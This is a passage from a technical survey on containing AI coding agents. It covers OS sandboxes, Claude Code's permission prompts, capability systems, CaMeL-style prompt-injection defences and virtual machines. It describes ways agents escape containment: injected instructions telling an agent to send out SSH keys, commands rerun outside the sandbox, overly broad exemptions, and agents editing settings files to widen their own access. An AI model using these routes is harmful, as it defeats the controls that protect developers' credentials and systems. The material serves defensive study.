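The Redis differences are within the normal variation between runs, so the test found no measurable loss of throughput with Sandlock. Docker ran at about 76% of the speed measured without a sandbox. But the Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which rarely involve the supervisor. In the separate test shown in the last row, the supervisor handled every message and the delay nearly tripled. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matters for an agent that waits a tenth of a second or more for a model's reply.

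There is less evidence on security. Sandlock passed all ten of its developers' checks, which included attempts to read a forbidden file and to connect to a host that wasn't on the allowed list. These checks confirm that the rules take effect, but nobody was actively trying to bypass them.

### Claude Code and approval fatigue

Claude Code began without a sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable because most users were developers who could judge a command, but approval fatigue appeared within weeks. In the company's data, users approved 93% of requests, and experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

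In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox based on bubblewrap and Seatbelt. Commands inside it could run without approval because the operating system limited what they could do, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

The figure measures convenience more directly than safety. Fewer prompts might lead people to read each one more carefully, but later evidence suggests this effect is small. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

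Anthropic published these results to support replacing prompts with an automatic classifier. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so real users might do better. Even so, if five in six people approve a dangerous command before they get tired, cutting the number of prompts won't make approval a reliable defence. The sandbox is valuable mainly for the actions it blocks whether or not anyone is paying attention.

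How much Claude Code's sandbox blocks depends heavily on its settings. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the user's SSH keys, but the current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". The sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, commands can write only to the project and a few other places, but they can read almost the whole computer, including credential files.

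With the default settings, a sandboxed command can read the SSH key on the laptop, and only the network limit stops the command from sending it away. The agent could still send the key out, because it receives the command's output and its web tools run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules.

A developer can close this gap by denying commands access to the home folder outside the project. Some commands need to use a secret, such as an access token for a website. On Linux, the sandbox can give the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token in requests to approved hosts, so the command can log in without holding the secret.

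### Exceptions granted from outside the sandbox

A program restricted by Landlock cannot loosen its own policy, but the process that launched it may be unrestricted and able to start the next command without a sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox even if the kernel has no flaw.

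Some tools don't work inside the sandbox, so when a command fails there, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without any check. If a developer has already written a rule approving the command, that rule also allows it to run outside the sandbox without a new prompt.

A strict mode turns these retries off. Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing. Anthropic's documentation describes a second setting that makes the program refuse to start instead. An organisation that relies on the sandbox needs both settings, and should enforce them centrally so that individual developers can't switch them off.

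The outside process can also follow instructions from an untrusted source. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. The company fixed them by ignoring a project's settings until the user accepts the project. Pirch and colleagues found a more basic problem in other agents. All four they tested enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text, so an attacker who takes control of the text processing can also defeat the file access controls.

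### Rules that are too broad

A sandbox that enforces its policy perfectly can still fail to contain an agent if the policy allows too much. An agent allowed to connect to Docker's control socket can effectively control the whole machine. If a developer exempts a script in the project folder from the sandbox, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the developer's full rights. A broad list of approved websites can give the agent somewhere to send stolen data.

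Claude Code also lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits. A command could then edit a startup file or the agent's own settings to widen the agent's access the next time they load.

Developers usually write such rules because the policy breaks tools they need, not out of indifference. For example, Docker commands fail in Claude Code's sandbox, as do Git connections over SSH on a Mac, and a broad exemption is the quickest way to get back to work.

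The defender's best response is to make a narrow rule as easy to set as a broad one. If a tool fails because it needs one more folder or website, the developer can then allow only that and keep the tool in the sandbox. Some rules shouldn't allow exceptions. While its file limits are on, Claude Code always blocks commands from writing to most of the files it loads settings and code from, even if the user has allowed writes to the folder that contains them.

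### Operations the policy misses

A policy can only limit what its mechanisms cover, and the kernel keeps gaining new features. Landlock's designers chose not to let a system update make an existing policy stricter, because that could break working programs. Until somebody updates it, an old sandbox on a new kernel therefore keeps allowing operations that only newer kernels can restrict.

Sandlock's filter has a similar weakness. It blocks a list of calls and passes a few others to the supervisor, and the kernel carries out the rest. A new dangerous call would get through until Sandlock's developers added it to the list. A filter that allowed only listed calls would fit the principle of fail-safe defaults better, but it would break harmless programs whenever a library began to use an unlisted call. That is a real drawback for a tool that has to run whatever a developer has installed.

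For older kernels, Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program applies the rules the kernel supports and skips the rest. Sandlock instead requires Linux 6.12 or later. Best effort makes sense for a program like an image viewer that restricts itself in case it has bugs, because partial protection is better than none. It is a poor choice for an agent if the developer has stopped reviewing commands because they assume the sandbox is complete.

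### Flaws in the shared kernel

All of these checks happen in the kernel or depend on it, so a program that takes over the kernel escapes even a well-written policy. The code that enforces the policy can also contain flaws. A flaw in Landlock, since fixed, could let a restricted program widen its own access to files.

Defenders can reduce this risk by blocking system calls that the agent doesn't need, stopping it from creating user namespaces, and installing kernel updates quickly. These measures leave fewer flaws that the agent can reach. But some calls have to stay open, because a program that can't open files or start other programs can't build or test software. Nobody can be confident that the code behind those calls is free of flaws.

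When the risk is high enough, it is better to stop sharing the kernel. Sandlock's developers recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on a system that several customers share. Sakkinen suggests using both approaches for coding agents. A fine-grained sandbox protects the files in the home folder, and it runs inside a disposable gVisor container that protects the rest of the system.

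## What do capability systems change, and what has been proved about them?

A program restricted by Landlock or seccomp can still request anything it can name from the kernel, whereas a program in a capability system can request only things for which it already holds a token, called a capability. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the idea in 1966, in a design for computers that run many people's programs at once. Their design gave each running computation a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one resource and specified what the computation could do with it.

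### Names, lists and tokens

Most operating systems store Anderson's table of permissions by column, so each file has an access control list of the accounts that may use it. A capability system stores the table by row, so each program has a list of the resources it may use. Both layouts hold the same information, and many researchers have treated them as equivalent. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this view overlooks how a program refers to a resource.

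With an access control list, the coding agent on the laptop gives the kernel the name of the SSH key file, and the kernel checks whether the developer's account may open it. The agent can use a name from any source, including a hostile web page, because the permission depends on the account. In a capability system, the kernel keeps a list of tokens, and the agent would ask to read "item 4", the token for the project folder. The agent handles only positions in this list, so it cannot forge a token for the key.

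The two designs also differ in whom they treat as a separate party. An access control list must name its parties, so in practice it lists user accounts, which rarely change. In a capability system, each running program has its own list of capabilities and can start another program with fewer rights. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system at the time that treated individual processes as separate parties. Landlock has since reduced this difference by giving each process its own limits, but a process under Landlock still refers to files by name.

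In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a small formal language to prove that the two designs differ. Their access-control rules allow everything their capability rules allow, and more. A program under the access-control rules can obtain and pass on a reference to something it has no right to change, and is stopped only if it tries to change it. The capability rules prevent it from obtaining the reference at all.

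### Hardy's confused deputy

The classic argument for joining name and permission comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, describes what happened:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system folder called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company gave it a licence to write to any file in that folder.
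2. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for the folder, and allowed it.
5. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

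Every check worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user but could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler can't refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. If it refuses only writes to BILL, somebody has to update it whenever the folder gains another sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file were also complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

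With capabilities, the compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user supplies a token for the debugging file instead of a name. A user without a token for BILL can't direct the debugging output there. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a similar fix for Unix. A separate launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, so the compiler never has to open a file by a name the user chose.

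### Why an agent is easily confused

The coding agent has a great deal of ambient authority, and Miller and colleagues stress that a program exercises such authority without selecting it. Such agents need account credentials, keys for online services and access to local files. The agent may also take direction from anyone whose text it reads. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context.

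Hardy's compiler kept the statistics file and the user's file apart in its own code, and lacked only a way to indicate the difference to the operating system. An agent is in a worse position in one respect, because its language model receives everything as one run of text and may not be able to identify whose request it is carrying out.

Suppose an attacker plants a comment in a library's documentation telling the agent to attach the SSH key to a bug report. With ambient authority, the agent can open the key file using only its name. In a capability system, it also needs a token for the file. The comment can't supply one and the agent doesn't hold one, so the attack fails even if the model is fooled.

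Capabilities don't stop every confused deputy attack, though. Rajani and colleagues proved that they can stop an attacker from choosing which file a deputy writes to, but not always from influencing what it writes to a file it is supposed to change. For example, a web server may need to write to a database but shouldn't pass on a hostile value. Capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks only under restrictions that "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes". Full provenance tracking, which labels each value with the parties that influenced it and checks the label before a write, prevents them all without those restrictions, but requires more computation while the program runs.

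### Delegation, confinement and revocation

A program can pass its tokens to another program, which is called delegation, and can weaken a token before passing it, which is called attenuation. The coding agent could give its test runner a read-only token for the project, a writable token for a temporary folder and no token for the network, without anyone editing a central policy or creating a new account.

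Critics argued that capability systems could not confine a program because tokens are easy to delegate and might spread to anyone. In an influential 1984 example, a program with low clearance stores a token in memory that a program with high clearance can read. The second program then uses the token to leak secrets to the lower clearance level. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can put tokens wherever they can put data. Nearly all capability systems keep tokens and data apart and control their transfer separately.

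In these systems, messages also travel only along capabilities. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already holds capabilities to both of them. A designer can prevent this by giving Alice no access to Bob, directly or through others. A set of programs is confined if no chain of capabilities connects it to the rest of the system. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof from 2000 that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce confinement.

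Capabilities can be revoked, although critics also argued that they could not. Alice cannot remove a capability from Bob's list, but she can arrange in advance to make it useless. Instead of a capability to Carol, she gives Bob one to a forwarder, which passes his messages on to Carol. Alice keeps control of the forwarder, and when she turns it off, Bob and anyone he shared the capability with lose access to Carol. In the same way, a launcher could give the coding agent a forwarder to the package registry and turn it off before the tests run.

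These answers work well for systems whose kernel or programming language protects the tokens. They don't apply to tokens that are only strings of characters, as many agent credentials are. An agent can copy a website access token into a message, and whoever reads the message can use it. In Claude Code's proxy arrangement, a command holds a placeholder instead of the real token. This is closer to a true capability because the placeholder is useless anywhere else.

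Confining capability tokens doesn't by itself confine information. If two programs can exchange data, one that can read a file can send its contents to the other. A covert channel may let them exchange data even when neither holds a capability to the other.

### Capsicum and WASI

Researchers at Cambridge and Google introduced Capsicum in 2010. It adds capabilities to Unix and is now part of FreeBSD. It builds on file descriptors, which Miller and colleagues regard as nearly equivalent to capabilities. A program opens what it needs and then enters capability mode, which it cannot leave. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that use a global name, such as a full file path. The program can use only the descriptors it already has or later receives, and each can be limited to certain rights, such as reading but not writing. If the program has a descriptor for a folder, it can still open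 the files inside.

A launcher could start the coding agent in this mode with descriptors for the project folder and the network proxy. However, most development tools find things by name. A compiler, for instance, looks for its libraries in standard places. Somebody would have to adapt each tool or write a wrapper for it, which is reasonable for a program that changes slowly but awkward for an agent that may install a new tool in the middle of a task. Capsicum is still a form of restriction, and a flaw in the FreeBSD kernel can undo it.

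WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of functions through which a host program can give WebAssembly code access to files, clocks and network connections. The host opens chosen folders in advance and gives the code a handle for each. The code can open files inside those folders but has no way to refer to files outside them. Because it can't make system calls directly, it can attack the kernel only through the functions the host provides or through the runtime, the software that executes WebAssembly. The runtime is therefore an important part of the trusted computing base.

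Adapting existing software to WASI takes even more work than adapting it to Capsicum. Developers have to compile their programs for WebAssembly, and WASI has had no standard way for one program to start another, which build tools do constantly. WASI therefore suits a single tool or plugin better than a whole coding agent.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a small kernel that uses capabilities for everything it controls, including memory and communication between programs. File systems and most device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. It can also serve as a hypervisor. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification, a mathematical description of what each system call should do. In other words, the code can do nothing that the specification doesn't allow:

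behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

This rules out many common kernel flaws, such as writing past the end of an area of memory. It doesn't show that the kernel is secure, because code can correctly implement an insecure specification. Two other proofs deal with security directly. The integrity proof, published in 2011, shows that a program cannot change anything its capabilities don't let it change. The confidentiality proof, published in 2013, shows that information cannot flow between parts of the system that the policy keeps apart. The confidentiality result is close to Rushby's requirement that an operation for Red leaves Black's view unchanged.

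The security proofs hold only if the system is configured correctly. If a developer gives an agent a capability to the wrong driver, the kernel will let the agent use that driver. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as its model describes, that the boot code starts the kernel in the right state, and that any devices that can write directly to memory are under control. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler and some hand-written assembly code were correct as well, though later work checked the compiled code for some processors.

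The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The results up to 2013 apply only to a single processor core, and the available proofs differ between processor types. Anyone relying on the kernel's verification therefore has to check that the proofs cover the version and settings they use.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, about 435 lines of C per person-year, Linux's 43 million lines would take about 100,000 person-years, and probably more because the parts of a large kernel interact in more ways. seL4 avoids much of this work by leaving drivers and file systems outside the kernel, but the proofs don't cover them. If an agent has a capability to an unverified file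 server, a flaw in that server could still expose every file it manages.

### Proofs written by AI

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the verification company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

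Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although length is a poor measure of difficulty. Nobody has to read all those lines, which would be impossible anyway. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense. People still have to check that the statement it proved is the one they care about.

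The proved statements are fairly narrow. They cover inputs under 64 MB to 239 test entry points, small programs that pass input to a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They rely on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor, a type few laptops use. A library might still return a wrong answer, or have a flaw in a function that none of the test programs call. The seL4 proof is much stronger for the code it covers, because it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires.

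For containment, the fall in cost probably matters more than these particular libraries. A verified image library makes it harder to take over an agent with a malicious image, but it doesn't strengthen the boundary around an agent that is already misbehaving. Strengthening that boundary would take proofs about kernels, hypervisors and WebAssembly runtimes. These are harder to verify because they handle many activities at once and interact closely with hardware, and because someone first has to specify what "secure" means for them.

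### CaMeL: labels on an agent's data

Even a perfect kernel cannot determine whether an email address came from the user or from a hostile web page. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is designed to track where such data comes from. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the untrusted content, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads untrusted content when the program needs it, for example to summarise a document, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and passes the results between steps without showing them to the privileged model.

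Suppose a user asks the agent to email a summary of meeting notes to a colleague. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result. Text planted in the notes could make the summary misleading, but it couldn't add a step that sends the notes to somebody else. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

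The interpreter also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy could block the email if the recipient's address came from the notes. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they work more like the provenance labels of Rajani and colleagues than like tokens that a program presents to use a resource.

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its first published results, a figure that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also cites. In a revised version of the CaMeL paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

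Others have measured a much larger penalty. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and ran all of AgentDojo. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policy checks turned on.

| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 |

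These figures may somewhat understate CaMeL's performance, because both groups were comparing it with their own systems and *SecureClaw* had to adapt the code to fit its tests. Different models and policies could also explain part of the gap. Even so, Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, and that some attacks succeeded with the checks off. It is therefore hard to protect the agent fully and keep it useful.

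CaMeL also costs more to run than an undefended agent. For the median task, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Each tool also needs its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect these policies to become hard to maintain in an organisation with hundreds of tools.

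CaMeL is least suited to tasks where the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences against prompt injection cannot support such tasks. They are common in coding, where an agent has to read an error message to decide which file to open, then read the file to decide what to do next. A plan written in advance would have to allow for so many possibilities that it would restrict the agent very little.

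### Gaps between protected parts

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent and doesn't automatically extend to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no additional policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent gave another an instruction that included text planted in a database, and the second agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

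Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair. Agents complete fewer tasks with the repair, though the drop is modest for the strongest models. The small difference between 0.2% and zero matters because an attacker who knows about the weakness the repair fixes would target it.

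Garby and colleagues found gaps within a single agent too, where a secret could leak because CaMeL's tracking missed some of the secret's effects. They built a language for writing agents in which every value has a label, and gave a machine-checked proof that secret or untrusted data cannot influence results it shouldn't, except where the program explicitly allows it. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the model, so it applies to any agent written in the language. The guarantee still depends on developers labeling the data sources correctly and putting checks on the sensitive tools.

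*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capabilities in the original sense. Its agent writes code in a safe subset of the programming language Scala. Before any of the code runs, a compiler checks which capabilities each piece can use. The agent can process a classified document only with code that cannot write a file or contact a server. It can also receive access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that would keep that access afterwards.

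Unlike CaMeL, this design doesn't need a complete plan in advance, so the agent can read a result and then write more code. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance. They also treat the model as a possible attacker, so the design is relevant to a hostile agent as well as a hijacked one. Its guarantees depend on the Scala compiler, the runtime and a library that handles all of the agent's access to the outside. An agent that also had an ordinary shell could bypass them.

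### When a useful agent needs many capabilities

A capability system limits an agent to the rights it has been granted, but a useful agent needs many rights. The coding agent needs to change the project, run programs, install libraries and send text to the model's provider. If hijacked, it could use these rights to delete the developer's work or add a hidden flaw to the code, without any token beyond those it already holds.

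The banking tests, which pair 16 tasks with nine attacks each, give some idea of how much this matters. Garby and colleagues judged that in 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, summarizing recent payments doesn't require a tool that sends money, so a plan without that tool defeats an attack that depends on it. In the other 47, about a third, a legitimate plan could provide everything the attack needed. That share is probably higher for a coding agent, whose tasks are longer and less predictable.

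Tracking where data came from can stop many of the remaining attacks, but some tasks require actions that a secure policy would forbid. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A policy against acting on the file's contents would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have blocked every legitimate payment requested this way.

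Exceptions can recover some of the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues let the planner mark specific untrusted data as acceptable before seeing it, so an attacker's text cannot influence that decision. Tallam and Miller suggest asking the user to confirm riskier actions instead. This works only if confirmations are rare, because users of Claude Code readily approved dangerous commands.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, CaMeL's privileged model would therefore have treated the theft as the task, and only the policy checks could have stopped it.

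Capabilities cannot make a necessary permission harmless, so the objection is correct on that point. But it is a weaker reason to keep ambient authority, which gives the agent the same necessary permissions plus all the unnecessary ones. How much capabilities help in practice depends on whether developers grant less access. A token for the whole home folder is still a capability, and so, in effect, is permission to use a website that accepts uploads from anyone.

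Each capability also lets a hostile agent reach the software that answers its requests. A capability for one file exposes the file server to attack, and a capability for a network connection exposes the network software. Removing capabilities therefore reduces the attack surface as well as the agent's rights. If a developer removes nearly all of them, the agent has only its own memory and perhaps one channel to the outside. On seL4, this arrangement is very close to one of Rushby's separate boxes.

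## How does a separate machine contain an agent, and how strong is the wall?

Developers who want to run an agent on a separate machine usually choose a virtual machine, because existing software runs in it without changes. The coding agent gets a complete Linux system with its own compilers, package manager and shell. It can have administrator rights there, since those rights apply only inside the virtual machine and the SSH key is kept outside it.

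Companies that run agents for many customers have largely settled on this design. *Tide* (2026), a paper on how hosted agents use memory, describes platforms from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and others that give each agent its own microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine. Customers share the physical host, so they need a stronger boundary than a shared kernel can offer. The microVM contains the agent's runtime, its files and every tool it starts.

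### What the occupant gets and what it can still reach

A virtual machine depends on support in the processor. The kernel inside it, called the guest kernel, manages memory as if it controlled the whole computer. But the processor translates every memory address a second time, using a table that only the hypervisor can change. A program that takes over the guest kernel can therefore read and rewrite everything in the virtual machine but cannot address anything outside it. Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor, so programs that mainly calculate lose very little speed.

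When the guest uses a device such as a disk, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. On Linux, the hypervisor has two parts. KVM, part of the host's kernel, controls the processor's virtualization support. An ordinary process outside the kernel, such as QEMU, sets up the virtual machine and imitates its devices.

Each connection between the guest and the host gives the occupant more host code to send requests to.

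| Connection | What handles it on the host | Can a developer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's virtualization support | The processor and its firmware | No |
| Hypervisor core | KVM, inside the host kernel | No |
| Virtual disk | Device code in QEMU or its equivalent, then the host's file code | Rarely |
| Network | Device code, then the host's network code | Only if the agent can reach its model some other way |
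| Shared folder | A file server that interprets names, links and permissions | Yes, by copying the project in and out |
| Display, sound, USB | Device code, often with graphics code behind it | Yes, for most coding agents |

### One disk write, from guest to host

Suppose the agent saves a corrected source file to its virtual disk. With Firecracker, a small replacement for QEMU, the data takes this route:

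1. The agent's editor asks the guest kernel to write the file. The guest kernel checks the file's permissions, and its file system chooses which numbered blocks of the disk will hold the data.
2. The guest kernel puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory, giving the block number, the length and the location of the data. It then signals the disk.
3. There is no real disk to receive the signal. The processor briefly pauses the guest and switches to KVM, which alerts the Firecracker process.
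4. Firecracker checks the request and asks the host kernel to write the data into one large file, which serves as the guest's entire disk.
5. The host kernel checks that system call against a seccomp filter on the Firecracker process. The host's own file system and disk driver then store the data.

The host handles only block numbers and data, never the source file's name or permissions. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured how much difference this makes by recording which lines of the host kernel ran while a program opened, read and wrote files. About 13,600 lines of the host's file-system code ran under Firecracker, compared with about 19,500 in an ordinary container.

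A hostile occupant that controls the guest kernel can put anything in the request, so the device code in the fourth step must treat every field as a possible attack. This code is one of the main places where a virtual machine's boundary can fail.

When the agent writes to a shared folder, the guest instead sends file operations, including file names, to a file server on the host, which changes the developer's real files. More host code has to handle input from the guest, and a careless agent can destroy those files. A virtual disk is safer, but the developer can't easily open the project in an editor on the laptop while the agent works on it.

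Firecracker also wrote files much faster than the other systems in these tests, partly because the version tested left data in the host's memory without forcing it onto the physical disk. If the host had crashed, work that the guest had recorded as saved could have been lost.

### Full virtual machines, microVMs and gVisor

QEMU can imitate a complete PC, including hardware that few agents need. Together with KVM, it has more than a million lines of code, and it can make up to 270 different system calls to the host.

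In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) described the smaller design that Amazon built for Lambda and Fargate, its services that run code from many customers on the same hardware. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. According to Amazon, Firecracker's only devices are a network connection, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. It has no graphics and doesn't give the guest direct access to physical hardware.

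A separate launcher, the jailer, puts the Firecracker process in its own namespaces and removes its privileges before the guest starts. A seccomp filter then limits the process to 36 system calls. An agent that took over this process would still be under these restrictions, and would have to get past the host kernel to control the machine.

The comparison of a million lines with 50,000 somewhat overstates Firecracker's advantage, because only the larger figure includes KVM. Firecracker also needs KVM and the Linux host, so both remain in its trusted computing base.

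gVisor, which Google developed, gives the occupant a new kernel without a simulated computer. Its central process, the Sentry, intercepts the occupant's system calls and answers most of them itself. In late 2019 it supported 237 of Linux's roughly 350 calls. It has its own network code, and a helper process opens files on its behalf. An attacker usually has to take over the Sentry first and then break out of the restrictions on it, as *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains.

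Like a virtual machine, gVisor's Sentry gives the occupant a separate kernel to use in place of the host's. But the Sentry itself runs as a process on the host's shared kernel, and only a policy limits what it can do there, as in the restriction approach. gVisor can use KVM to intercept system calls, but its default method since 2023 uses seccomp and needs no virtualization support from the processor.

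Williams, Koller and Lum (2018) argued in *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* that a boundary without a virtual machine does not have to be weaker. In their view, virtual machines isolate well because they rely on simple, low-level services from the host, which need less kernel code. Any application could have an equally simple interface to the host if its developers moved parts of the kernel, such as the network code, into an ordinary process.

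gVisor follows much of this advice, and the measurements by Anjali and colleagues are a useful check on how far it succeeds. They ran four tests, covering calculation, networking, memory and files, on a host whose kernel had 806,318 lines in the build they measured.

| | Ordinary process | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System calls allowed to the host | about 350 | all but 44 | 53 | 36 |
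| Host kernel lines run across the four tests | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |

gVisor ran slightly more host kernel code than a container, even though it allows about a sixth as many system calls. Much of it was the same code. In the memory test, for instance, a container called one of the host's memory functions more than a million times and gVisor called it only 5,382 times, but both used the function. The number of permitted system calls is therefore a poor guide to how much of the host an occupant can affect.

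The tests don't show that an ordinary process is the safest of the four, because they counted the lines that harmless programs ran, and a hostile program would try to reach others. An ordinary process can try any of the 350 calls with any arguments. Under gVisor, the Sentry selects the calls and their arguments, so a kernel flaw that depends on a strange argument may be out of reach. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that small benchmarks give only a hint about security.

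### Start-up, memory and speed

Published start-up times differ by a factor of more than 20, mainly because researchers time different things. *Firecracker* gives Amazon's own figure of about 100 milliseconds to boot, or 150 including the request to start. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that Firecracker took about 350 milliseconds, longer than QEMU. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the time from starting the virtual machine to having a container running inside it.

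| Start-up time in seconds | Docker | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Firecracker*, boot only | – | – | – | 0.10–0.15 |
| *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* | – | – | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| *Goldilocks Isolation*, complete container start | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The last row matters most to a developer, who has to wait for the whole process. It comes from a paper presenting a rival system, Edera, but the paper's explanation for the longer times is reasonable. That explanation doesn't account for the gap between the first two rows, which may come from different hardware and kernel settings, or from Amazon knowing how to tune its own software.

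An agent that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new Firecracker machine, would need 72 seconds of start-up time for every minute of work. *Sandlock* similarly objects that microVMs can be excessive for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. As with containers, platforms usually avoid this by keeping one machine running for the whole session. A platform can also boot a machine once, install the project's libraries, save a snapshot of its memory and processor state, and restore copies of it in milliseconds.

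Memory matters most to companies that run thousands of agents. Amazon measured a memory overhead of about 3 MB per Firecracker machine and 131 MB per QEMU machine. Lambda functions can be as small as 128 MB, so a server with 1 TB of memory could hold about 8,000 of them. For 8,000 machines, QEMU's overhead alone would fill the server, while Firecracker's would take about 24 GB.

*Quark* (2023), which introduces another lightweight system, reports 184 MB of memory for Kata with QEMU and 12 MB for Quark. These figures include the guest kernel, whereas Amazon's cover the process that runs the machine. A developer running one agent on a laptop would hardly notice any of these amounts.

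Once a program is running, how much isolation slows it depends on what the program does. Anjali and colleagues found no meaningful difference in calculation speed. A network round trip took 146 microseconds on the host, 319 with gVisor and 371 with Firecracker. gVisor reached only about 0.8 gigabits per second over a 10-gigabit link, while Firecracker came close to full speed. Firecracker was slow at reading small pieces of data from disk. In Amazon's tests, it completed about 13,000 reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Both sets of results date from 2020, and the software has changed since.

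These delays are minor for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. A model call takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The paper treats the slower reads as unimportant because the model isn't waiting for them, but a coding agent may have to wait while a build reads thousands of files. *Sandlock* adds that some build tools depend on details of Linux's system calls that gVisor may not reproduce exactly.

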